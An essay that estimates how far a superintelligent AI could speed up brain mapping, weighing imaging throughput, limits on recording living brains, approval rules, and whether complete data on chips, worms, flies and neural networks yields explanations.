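Digital twins can replace some laboratory experiments, but people or robots still have to make the recordings that train the twins and run the tests that check them. With ample money and as many robots as it could use, a superintelligent AI could speed up work on dead brains enormously, because much of that work is imaging, which many microscopes can do at the same time. Work on living brains would be harder to speed up. Living brains scatter light, can overheat and grow slowly, and experiments on them are limited by the need to protect the person or animal.

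### Microscope-years

Making a wiring map requires imaging the whole brain in enough detail to show every synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay from the forum LessWrong, estimates that imaging a mouse brain takes about 80 microscope-years, or 80 years of continuous running by one electron microscope. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

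The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues projects that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes four years. The essay draws on this survey but describes the scan as already done. Nobody appears to have finished scanning a whole mouse brain in this much detail. The Allen Institute, which leads one of the centres working towards such a scan, describes the task as scaling up its methods.

The projection divides a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres into 5 × 10¹⁷ points, each 10 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, average 100 to 200 million points a second after allowing for stoppages and changes of sample. At the higher rate, one microscope would take 2.5 billion seconds, or 79 years, to scan the whole brain, and at the lower rate it would take twice as long.

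Real scans have been slower. According to *Synchrotron X-ray imaging of soft biological tissues*, the cubic millimetre of human cortex took 326 days to image. At that pace, a mouse brain would need about 450 microscope-years. The comparison isn't exact, because those images were finer than those in the projection and microscopes have since improved. But a current Allen Institute project is meant to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes, which is about one cubic millimetre per microscope-year. An estimate of 80 microscope-years is therefore optimistic, unless the microscopes will be idle for most of the project.

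Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel, might be much faster. A team used a version called LICONN, which expands tissue 16-fold in each direction, to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. Another instrument, ExA-SPIM, collects points 56 times as fast and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour. Dividing the time LICONN would need for a human brain by 56 gives the essay's most optimistic estimate, 16,000 microscope-years.

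| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, as projected | 80 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, at the pace of the human sample | about 450 | about 1.1 million |
| Expansion microscopy, at LICONN's pace | about 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, with LICONN's detail and ExA-SPIM's speed | about 7 | 16,000 |

Nobody has yet combined that detail with that speed. LICONN can separate features about 20 nanometres apart, while ExA-SPIM's limit is about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse for tracing every fibre. A new lens and greater expansion should bring ExA-SPIM to between 50 and 150 nanometres. The final row of the table therefore describes a microscope that doesn't exist yet, although existing methods achieve its detail and speed separately.

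Expanding brain tissue 16-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 4,096, so a human brain would become nearly five cubic metres of gel. Raw images of the brain would take up about 10²¹ bytes, but by the essay's estimate, the wiring alone could fit into about two petabytes, or 500,000 times less.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) compares electron microscopy with expansion methods and concludes that mouse connectomes could soon be feasible but that human ones are further off. Huffman's employer, E11 Bio, is developing an expansion method, which is a possible conflict of interest, but the figures above support the same conclusion.

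### Why extra microscopes stop helping

If each trial run needs W microscope-years of imaging, n microscopes share the work, and preparation and analysis take a time p, then k trials in a row take

T = k × (p + W/n)

Adding microscopes shortens only the imaging time, W/n. Before imaging, robots would have to preserve the brain, cut it up, set it in gel, expand it and stain it, and the essay estimates that these steps would take at least several weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a protocol for thin slices that takes only four or five days. A whole brain takes longer because there is much more tissue to process, and larger pieces take longer to soak up the chemicals.

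The number of trials matters because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers later realized they had not stained an important receptor, they could not go back and stain it. According to the essay, they would therefore probably scan at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before risking a human one.

Suppose imaging a mouse brain takes seven microscope-years, so 84 microscopes working together can finish in one month. If preparation and analysis take another month, four successive trials take eight months. Ten times as many microscopes would reduce this to 4.4 months, but no number could reduce it below four. Scanning four brains at once wouldn't help if each trial is meant to correct mistakes found in the one before. A superintelligent AI might need fewer trials, or might test several versions of the method side by side and keep the best. It couldn't be sure of getting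 everything right the first time, because some mistakes would come from facts about brains that nobody had yet observed.

### A human emulation in about a year

The essay concludes that emulating a human brain would take about a year or more even after superintelligent AI arrives. The author assumes that AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free, so the remaining work would be physical.

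| Stage | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemistry and the number of microscopes |

These stages mostly have to happen in sequence, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The first stage is necessary because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly a neuron reacts to its inputs or how its synapses change when the animal learns.

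Completing the last stage, 16,000 microscope-years of imaging, in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes running without a break. At the current ExA-SPIM price of $175,000 to $250,000 per system, they would cost between $8 billion and $24 billion. Factories would have to build them during the work on cells and mice, before anyone knew that the design was right. The essay estimates that a year-long scan would need only 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, about as many as a single large factory employs. The author expects parts to be harder to obtain than people to assemble them.

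The first stage is the least certain, because nobody knows how many measurements of neurons it would take. By the essay's estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of these experiments. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. An AI could improve the simulations, but it could do little to make neurons mature sooner.

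Some of the essay's assumptions may be too pessimistic, since the author admits not trying very hard to think of better scanning methods that a superintelligence might find. Others look too optimistic. Schons, whom the essay quotes, doubts that AI's gains would multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, and no one has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. I trust the estimate more as a minimum than as a forecast.

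A functional map wouldn't have to wait for an emulation, but it does need experiments on living brains.

### Light, heat, space and data

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examines what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. Amodei and Kording, who now disagree about how far AI can speed up science, were both co-authors. The team presented its figures as first approximations and hoped readers would find ways around the limits.

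Brain tissue scatters visible light, which typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres before it is deflected. If the average distance is 100 micrometres, about 1 part in 22,000 of the light (e⁻¹⁰) gets through a millimetre of tissue without being deflected. At five millimetres, roughly the middle of a mouse's brain, the share is e⁻⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. Infrared light travels further, so microscopes that use it can image about a millimetre deep.

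Those microscopes work by firing brief, intense pulses of infrared light at each neuron, and the light turns into heat. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that a brain can tolerate about 2 °C of warming for some hours. Blood removes about 0.038 watts from each gram of brain for every degree of warming, so a half-gram mouse brain can shed about

0.038 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04 watts,

before we allow for the heat that it produces itself. A single pulse of 0.1 billionths of a joule for each of 100 million neurons, a thousand times a second, would deliver 10 watts. That is 250 times the limit, and it would warm the brain by 2 °C in less than half a second.

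Electrodes avoid both problems but take up space. An electrode can detect spikes from neurons up to about 130 micrometres away, so 130,000 recording sites could in principle cover a mouse's brain. But each site would pick up about 800 neurons, too many to tell apart. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that software could never separate more than about 100 neurons per site, which raises the number of sites needed to 750,000. The software of 2013 could separate only about ten, which would require 7.5 million sites. For 7.5 million wires to displace less than 1 per cent of the brain, each could be no more than about 0.4 micrometres thick. Manufacturers can make wires that thin, but nobody knows how to put millions of them into a brain without cutting the blood vessels and fibres in their way.

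The data would come to about 100 billion bits a second, or 45 terabytes an hour. An optical fibre can carry that much. Tiny wireless recorders scattered through the brain would use too much power sending it by radio. Their electronics would also have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2013.

Avoiding one of these limits often means running into another. A brighter light reaches deeper but produces more heat, and a lens inside the brain has to displace some of the cloudy tissue to get past it.

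### What better instruments have changed

Microscopes could record hundreds to thousands of neurons in an active mouse in 2013, and can now record up to a million. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons six to ten times a second in the mouse whose cortex they later mapped, in 14 sessions over six days. Newer indicators glow in response to a cell's voltage instead of its calcium, and they respond fast enough to show single spikes. One team used them to record more than 300 neurons in a mouse's cortex 400 times a second for over 20 minutes. Microscopes that weigh less than three grams can record about 1,000 neurons while a mouse runs around.

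Microscopes could already image more than a millimetre into a mouse's brain in 2013, and the limit is still about 1.5 millimetres. Better instruments have let researchers record more neurons, but light scattering still limits the depth. Electrodes reach deeper, but the 3,072 channels that Chang and colleagues used in 2026 are about 1/240 of the 750,000 sites needed to record a whole mouse brain, even with ideal software.

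Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no existing or easily foreseeable technology will record all of a mouse's neurons at once fast enough to follow their activity. They allow one speculative exception, tiny wireless implants called "neural dust". An AI could still combine partial recordings, as the International Brain Laboratory did, but it would need many mice.

### Half a year with a mouse

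A typical experiment on a trained mouse takes roughly four to six months from conception to the last recording.

| Step | Typical time | What an AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and growth to adulthood | 9 to 11 weeks | Keep adult mice in stock |
| Surgery, recovery and time for an added gene to take effect | 2 to 4 weeks | Use robots to operate, though healing would take as long as before |
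| Training | 3 to 8 weeks | Find better lessons or simpler tasks |
| Recording | 1 to 2 weeks | Record more neurons in each session |

Breeding is the easiest delay to avoid. If the laboratory has adult mice ready and delivers any new gene with a virus, it can finish an experiment in 6 to 14 weeks. Four in a row would take between about six months and just over a year. If the experiment needs a new strain, or is about how the brain develops, the AI would have to wait for mice to be born and grow up. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse's brain keeps gaining neurons until the animal is about 15 weeks old.

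Large projects take far longer than this, and most of the extra time is not spent working with mice. The recordings for the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex lasted less than 19 hours in total, but NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain* reports that the whole project took more than 150 scientists over seven years. An early set of recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, covering 115 mice, came to about 150 hours, less than a week of continuous recording.

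This is some of the best evidence for a large acceleration. If only six months of the seven years of work depended on the mice, an AI that removed every other delay would finish 14 times faster. The true gain would be smaller, because the researchers also had to slice and image the tissue and invent many of their methods. A clever AI might invent methods faster, but it could hardly do so without tests.

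### Waiting for patients

The main limit on recording in people is the lack of opportunities. Surgeons can record single neurons only when someone needs an operation anyway, and then only for a few minutes. In one study they recorded 596 neurons from eight patients, or about 75 each. At that rate, matching the 62,857 neurons in the main analyses of the mouse decision map would require about 840 patients. The recordings would also come only from parts of the brain where surgeons had a medical reason to operate. More robots would not increase the number of patients, though hospitals could ask a larger share of them to take part.

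Permanent implants provide much more time. By 2025, three people with paralysis had used implants from the company Neuralink for a total of more than 4,900 hours. Each implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts. In one patient some threads pulled back after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software. If such implants became common treatments, an AI could collect years of recordings from people going about their lives. But this would first require good evidence that the implants were safe over those years, and the only sure way to learn how they perform over several years is to follow patients for that long.

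Scanners don't require surgery, but they have physical limits too. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a scanner that detects signals from water, as MRI does, can't resolve details much smaller than 40 micrometres or events much shorter than 100 milliseconds, because water molecules drift too far during the measurement and take too long to recover from each pulse. A cube 40 micrometres wide in a mouse's cortex would contain about six neurons, and a spike lasts only about two milliseconds. Ordinary fMRI has much coarser resolution.

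### Permission

Animal research needs approval almost everywhere. A 2010 European Union directive requires laboratories to obtain permission for each project in advance and gives the authorities 40 working days to decide. It also bars experiments on animals where European law recognises another way to get the result. Even if an AI could write a perfect application in a second, the authorities would still need time to read it. But one broad application could cover many experiments, so a laboratory would not have to wait before each one. The number of animals may be a harder problem. A laboratory that ran a thousand times as many experiments of the same kind would use a thousand times as many mice, and many people would object.

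Human experiments face stricter rules. Researchers need an ethics board's approval and each volunteer's informed consent, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to review a proposal to test a risky new implant. Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers can't use optogenetics to map a living person's brain, partly because of ethical barriers and partly because it is difficult to deliver genes and light safely. Better technology could solve the delivery problems. It could also reduce the ethical barriers, since much of the concern is about risk, but healthy people would still be entitled to refuse.

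Mapping the wiring of a human brain would require a donor who had died. Technicians have to treat the brain with chemicals at the time of death or very soon afterwards to preserve its fine structure. Volunteers could donate their brains, but the mapping would have to wait until they died. If the AI also needed recordings of the same brain's activity, it would have to make them while the donor was alive.

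### Swelling the brain instead of improving the lens

In 1979, the year he described the need for something like optogenetics, Francis Crick also said it was impossible to get the "exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Princeton University's *First time scientists map half billion connections allow mice see* (2025) recalls this remark in its announcement of a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The map is unfinished and the recordings missed many neurons, but the result is close enough to Crick's description to be a reason for caution about calling other measurements impossible.

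Expansion microscopy is a better example because it works around a law of physics. The wavelength of light prevents an ordinary microscope, however good its lenses, from separating features closer than about 250 nanometres, and some fibres in the brain are only 50 nanometres wide. The inventors enlarged the tissue instead. After a 16-fold expansion, 250 nanometres in the enlarged tissue correspond to about 16 in the original brain, so the limit no longer prevents the measurement. Payne estimates that the approach can match electron microscopes for detail and speed at a tenth of the cost.

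Ten years passed between the first paper on expansion microscopy, in 2015, and LICONN's dense reconstruction, in 2025. Running the chemistry can't have taken most of that time, because a five-day protocol can be repeated about 70 times a year, and many more times if attempts run in parallel. If the method needed 100 successive improvements, an AI with robots could have made them in about a year and a half. Amodei's tenfold acceleration therefore looks quite plausible for methods that work on dead tissue.

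X-rays may make imaging faster because they pass through thick tissue, so nobody would have to cut it into millions of slices. *Q&A*, a 2017 article on mapping brains with X-rays from particle accelerators, calculated that an ideal machine could image a human brain in about 12 days, though it called that speed unrealistic. The images would show details of about one micrometre, but *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* points out that we have to see the synapses themselves to be sure of the wiring. Imaging at 20 nanometres would require 125,000 times as many points, which would take about 4,000 years at the same speed per point. Finer X-ray imaging also damages the tissue more.

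Researchers can't swell a living brain, but they might be able to do the difficult part of a recording after the animal dies. In the molecular ticker tapes that Amodei hopes for, each neuron would write its activity into a growing strand of DNA, which scientists would later read from the dead tissue. This wouldn't require getting light out of the brain or putting wires into it. Marblestone and colleagues found that the method would need little energy or space. The main difficulty is timing, because the molecules that copy DNA drift out of sync with one another. Recording changes over seconds looks feasible with known parts, but recording single spikes would need new ones. An AI would have to develop these in living cells and animals, where each attempt takes weeks or months instead of days.

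### Which limits would give way

The limits on measurement differ in what it would take to remove them.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What could remove or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Scattered light, heat, the drift of water molecules | A method that measures something else |
| Biological | Growth, healing, learning, the maturing of neurons | Fewer rounds of experiments, animals kept ready, cells in a dish |
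| Industrial | Too few microscopes, probes, robots and computers | Money, factories and time to build them |
| Social | Approval, consent, the number of patients and donors | Other people's decisions |

An AI with money and robots could do most about industrial limits, which account for most of the cost of scanning dead tissue. It could therefore complete a wiring map of a mouse brain within a year or two of its arrival, and one of a human brain some years later if donors came forward. Perturbation maps of the mouse brain would take longer because every round needs living animals, but each round could include thousands of experiments. Perturbation maps of the human brain would depend most on consent and safety. An AI could reduce the need for these maps by learning from animals and from patients already in treatment, but it would still need volunteers to study abilities that only people have,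 such as language.

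## Whether complete data would explain how a brain works

An AI that overcame all these limits and measured everything about a brain would still have to work out what the data mean. We can get a sense of how hard that might be from systems that researchers have already measured almost completely. They know every connection in some computer chips and every number in an artificial neural network. For the worm and the fly, they have the wiring but lack much of the other data.

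### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. Kording is the neuroscientist who now argues that physical work limits how far AI can speed up research. The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced the wires, much as neuroscientists map a brain. Their work gave Jonas and Kording a complete connectome, or wiring map, of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), accurate enough to run old video games in simulation.

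Jonas and Kording simulated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment and remove any of them. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers understand the chip in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this description.

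They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games. If these were neurons, a researcher might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

But the chip went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong, and its transistors belong to circuits with general jobs such as adding. Suppose Donkey Kong has to carry a 1 from one column to the next during start-up, while the other games happen not to. Removing a transistor from the carrying circuit will then stop only Donkey Kong. A researcher who concludes that Donkey Kong needs this transistor is right, but "Donkey Kong transistor" is a poor description of a part that helps the chip add.

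The other methods had similar problems.

| Method | What it seemed to show | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type, though some of the groups share a role |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of a pixel | The examples have no direct link to brightness |
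| Averaging activity over small areas | Different areas have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) does not influence the other registers | It does, though some of the other links found were real |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

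Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors. Brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip, which would make some of these methods more useful on brains. In other ways the chip should have been easier to study, since it has no randomness and can't reorganise itself after damage. They think removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a game. But it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one brain function.

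In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) compares neuroscience today with a 2014 book of predictions and finds that the analysis tools are similar, with one conspicuous exception, presumably AI.

### AI agents that work out circuits

An analyst who could choose the chip's inputs might learn more than one who watched it start a game. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents send any signals they liked to a circuit and observe the output, but not look inside. The agents had six hours to test the circuit and design a replacement. The 18 circuits included processors, an image decoder and a motor controller.

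Across 648 attempts by six combinations of model and agent software, 15.7 per cent of the replacements passed every hidden test. The two strongest models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-6-Astra held the input steady and noticed that the circuit gave one nonzero result for every 1,024 inputs. It inferred from this and from the circuit's use of memory that the circuit was calculating a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It then worked out the exact rounding rule and built a version that passed all 101 tests. This is much closer to an engineer's approach than to anything in Jonas and Kording's table.

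In half of the attempts, the agents received a description of what the circuit was for. They succeeded in 51 of the 324 attempts with the description and 51 of the 324 without it. The description may have made no difference partly because the agents often recognised the circuit anyway. In 183 of the attempts without a description, they named the exact type of circuit and used that knowledge, but only 44 of those attempts fully succeeded. Knowing what a circuit does is very different from knowing how it does it, so a brain map with a correct label on every region could still leave most of the brain's workings unexplained.

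Other near misses came from gaps in testing. One agent built a network circuit that worked except when sending data to the address 255.255.255.255, which needs special treatment. The agent had never tried that address. A model of a brain could likewise match the results of every experiment so far and still fail in a situation nobody had thought to test.

AI can explain more when it has the wiring too. Gou and colleagues cite a 2026 system called LOCA, which starts from a chip's full wiring diagram and recovers readable code that is provably equivalent to the circuit. So for some chips, complete data and a capable AI are enough to produce a description engineers can use. However, people designed those chips from a small set of standard parts whose behaviour is known exactly, and AI models may have seen similar designs in training. Neurons vary much more, and researchers would have to measure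 how each type responds before attempting the same with a brain.

### What the worm's wiring left out

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the original version had a major gap among the neurons of the nerve cord. Researchers have used the diagram to work out how some circuits turn sensation into movement. The original project had the larger goal of relating the worm's genes and nervous system to its behaviour, which Jain and Lichtman write has remained out of reach. They think this is because evolution keeps useful accidents and builds on them, which makes an animal hard to reverse engineer.

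Researchers also lacked some of the data. As we saw at the start, signals in a living worm often don't follow the wiring. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the two differ in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They simulated the worm's network, using the wiring to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. They then compared the simulated responses with those they had measured in 113 worms.

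Neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others, but its predictions of response size were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair of neurons. The researchers then had a computer choose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong guesses about strength could not fully explain the simulation's errors.

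In mutant worms that release far fewer of the chemical messengers that travel outside the synapses, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still not well. The measured map of signals also predicted worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

The worms were immobilised and less active than normal, so the figures might differ in a crawling worm. Even so, a list of every synapse is clearly far from complete data. Nearly forty years with a wiring diagram were not enough to explain how the worm's brain works, but that doesn't show whether complete data would be.

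Models of small parts of the worm's nervous system have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Without any stimulus, the simulation settled into a state that favoured forward movement, in line with an earlier study of the worm's network. Results for larger networks are less encouraging. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* found that the groups of neurons that worked together in a wiring-based simulation differed from those in Randi and colleagues' measurements, although the simulation and the measurements did not cover exactly the same neurons.

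The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) reported in December that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation promotes whole brain emulation, so it has no reason to understate progress. It also helps run a contest with a $100,000 grand prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a map of synapses alone. The organisers had awarded smaller prizes for promising work, but nobody had won the grand prize. The contest would be a good test for a superintelligent AI, because a clever analyst might find a memory in an existing map, if synapses alone are enough to identify it.

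### Predictions from the fly's wiring

Researchers have learned more from the fly's wiring. The Carboncopies Foundation describes two models from 2024. Philip Shiu and co-workers simulated the fly's brain from its connectome, using very simple model neurons, and correctly predicted neural activity and behaviour, including responses involved in feeding and walking. Janne Lappalainen and co-workers used machine learning to fill in properties missing from the connectome. They trained a network that had the fly's wiring to do a task suited to the circuit, and it reproduced known computations such as detecting motion.

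These are real successes, because a model with the wrong wiring would have been unlikely to get the answers right. But the researchers already knew roughly what these circuits were for, which is not true of most of the fly's brain. An automated literature search in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (Yin and Cardona, 2026) matched published functions to only 411 of about 9,000 cell types, or less than 5 per cent.

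Yin and Cardona used a language model to suggest what the rest do. For each cell type, they calculated how strongly signals could reach it from the senses and from cells with known functions. They multiplied the strengths of the connections along each route, so a connection of 0.2 followed by one of 0.1 gives 0.02. They then gave the model these figures and short descriptions of what the known cells do.

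To test the method, they hid the known functions of 488 cell types one at a time and compared the model's answers with the published descriptions. The answers were closer in meaning to the right cell's description than to those of other cells, as measured by another AI model. This is a fairly weak test, since two descriptions can both be about vision and still disagree on every detail.

In a second comparison, the model received the wiring without the functions or names of the neighbouring cells, and 77 per cent of its answers were worse. For example, one cell type helps the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, but from the wiring alone the model described it as weighing signals from the left side of the body and did not mention feeding. With the neighbours' functions restored, the model did nearly as well when every cell had a made-up name as with the real ones, so it was not just reproducing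 papers from its training data.

One prediction agreed with an experiment published after the model's release. In the model, a certain visual cell type responds most when the other senses are quiet, partly because another cell type inhibits it. In the experiment, the visual cells responded more to light after the fly had lost its antennae, and silencing the inhibiting cells improved visual learning. Yin and Cardona found only one suitable paper for this comparison, so they did not pick the best match from many, but it is a single match among about 9,000 predictions.

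With this method, each answer helps to work out related ones, so an AI might need experiments on only a few hundred well-chosen cell types before it could make good guesses about the rest. That would save much time if the AI could also identify which of its guesses were likely to be wrong.

### Networks in which every number is known

Artificial neural networks are the closest thing we have to a brain with complete data. Researchers can read the strength of every connection, record every unit, change any value and repeat an experiment exactly. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside these networks, borrows many methods from neuroscience. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter followed by the views of eight experts, reports that in 2020 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues proposed spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and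 connection.

This work has produced some convincing results. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes small circuits that language models use for arithmetic or for recalling facts. Researchers have also found patterns of activity that stand for particular things, including the Golden Gate Bridge. If they add one fixed list of numbers to a model's activity when it reads "good", it answers "bad", and a different list makes it answer "bueno". The same lists work in other contexts, which is good evidence that they capture something general about opposites or Spanish.

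Researchers also use AI to do some of the explaining. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a team that trained a second network to find understandable features inside a network trained on calcium recordings of a brain. This could help neuroscientists get ideas from digital twins, but the features still need checking, and the second network must itself be understood.

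These results each explain part of a network, but a complete explanation may be much harder to find. *Trading places* points to mathematical results in which the number of experiments needed to understand every circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the worst case, researchers would have to silence every possible group of neurons, and n neurons form 2ⁿ groups. That is about a million groups for 20 neurons and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the worm's 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No superintelligence could run that many experiments. But the worst case is a network constructed to be as hard to analyze as possible. Real brains probably have enough regularity for a good analyst to skip nearly all of the groups, though nobody knows how many would remain.

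Experiments on artificial networks have also exposed errors that neuroscientists could easily make. Stimulating part of a network can change the network's output even when that part normally has no role. Suppose the output is A + B, and B is always 0 in ordinary use. Forcing B to 1 changes the output, so B seems to matter, although the output normally depends only on A. Activating neurons with light could mislead researchers in the same way, unless they also silenced the neurons during normal behaviour. Simplified summaries of a network's activity can also mislead, because they may describe the network well on familiar inputs but badly on new ones.

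Research on these networks happens entirely in software, so slow mouse experiments and scarce microscopes can't be the reason they remain partly unexplained. It also means that extra copies of a superintelligent AI, and faster thinking, would help immediately. If progress is slow because there are too few good researchers, the AI could soon make up for the shortage. But if large networks have no short explanation, the AI would only discover this sooner than people would.

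An AI could also practice on artificial networks. In an essay in The Transmitter, Mariya Toneva recommends treating AI models as model organisms that researchers can perturb and alter, rather than as finished explanations of the brain. Jonas and Kording proposed something similar for chips. Testing methods on both, where an AI can check the answers, would take computer time but no animals. The AI could then apply the methods that work to brains.

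### Is predicting a brain the same as understanding it?

Jain and Lichtman define understanding by what a model can do. They want it to simulate a circuit, predict the effects of silencing neurons, and generate artificial connectomes that nobody can tell from real ones. To do the last of these well, a model would have to learn the rules by which brains are wired. Jain and Lichtman see little hope of a simple explanation that people could work out by hand, so they want AI to help interpret the data as well as collect it.

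Serre and Pavlick, both at Brown University, reply that good predictions do not guarantee an explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles, but the planets do not move that way. A modern example is Centaur, an AI model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that it sometimes did well without any information about the task, by picking up patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which is not how people decide. Serre and Pavlick worry that neuroscientists will end up with models of the brain that they can't understand either.

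The Transmitter's essay on AI without understanding describes a similar failure in physics. Keyon Vafa and co-workers simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a network to predict where each planet would go next. The predictions were very accurate. The researchers then trained the network further to calculate the force on each planet. Newton's law for that force is

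F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's answers implied a different law for each set of orbits the researchers examined, and none of the laws made sense. It had learned many rules of thumb that worked for the orbits in its training data. Every orbit in those data followed from a single equation, and the network still did not find it.

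The disagreement is narrower than it appears. *Trading places* describes a common view in statistics and machine learning that a causal explanation is a prediction that stays true when someone intervenes. For example, the drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and may also cause headaches. We could use the headaches to predict who will improve, but a painkiller that removed them would not undo the improvement. A model that had learned only the correlation would wrongly predict that it would. Jain and Lichtman's test of silencing neurons would catch such mistakes, so a model that passed it would meet part of Serre and Pavlick's demand for mechanisms.

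Even with complete data, an AI might not fully explain how a brain works. In *LUCA*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated network of 20 made-up genes, which the agents could block or boost to observe the results. In some trials, a gene or an outside signal was stuck in an abnormal state, and the agent had to name the fault before trying to repair the damage. At medium difficulty, four of the seven language models scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for repairs but no more than 0.55 for diagnosis. These models often found a gene that compensated for the fault without identifying the fault itself.

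The agents sometimes failed even when they had the evidence they needed. In 56 sessions the fault was a stuck signal, and in 36 of them the agent ran the experiment that would have distinguished this from a stuck gene. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for diagnosis. These were older models, and the researchers have since fixed errors in the test that affected some results, so the exact scores may change. A superintelligent AI should reason better than this, but people judging its work would face the same difficulty, because a successful treatment would not prove that the AI had found the cause.

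One question in Brunton and Mineault's debate, published in The Journal of Neuroscience on 11 November 2026, is whether an explanation requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes the case for including one. An animal's movements determine what it senses next, so the body shapes what the brain has to do. When a mouse turns its head, for instance, its view changes. A model given only a fixed film cannot learn how the mouse's actions affect what it sees.

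How much the body matters probably depends on the function. We could learn a good deal about how the visual cortex detects edges without modelling muscles, but a model of walking that left out the legs would miss most of the problem. Including the body would give an AI more to measure, but muscles and joints are much easier to observe than neurons, so this should not add much time.

### An explanation that only an AI could follow

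A superintelligent AI might find an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention but is too long for anyone to understand. The examples so far show why this case is difficult.

| Explanation | Predicts ordinary behaviour | Predicts the effects of interventions | People can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's astronomy | Yes | No | Yes |
| The network trained on orbits | Yes | No | No |
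| Newton's law of gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI's explanation of a brain, in this example | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI's explanation would count as a functional map under our definition, and a surgeon could use it to predict what would happen if she removed a piece of tissue. People already use maps that no one has memorized. Researchers, for example, can look up the connections they need in the fly's connectome.

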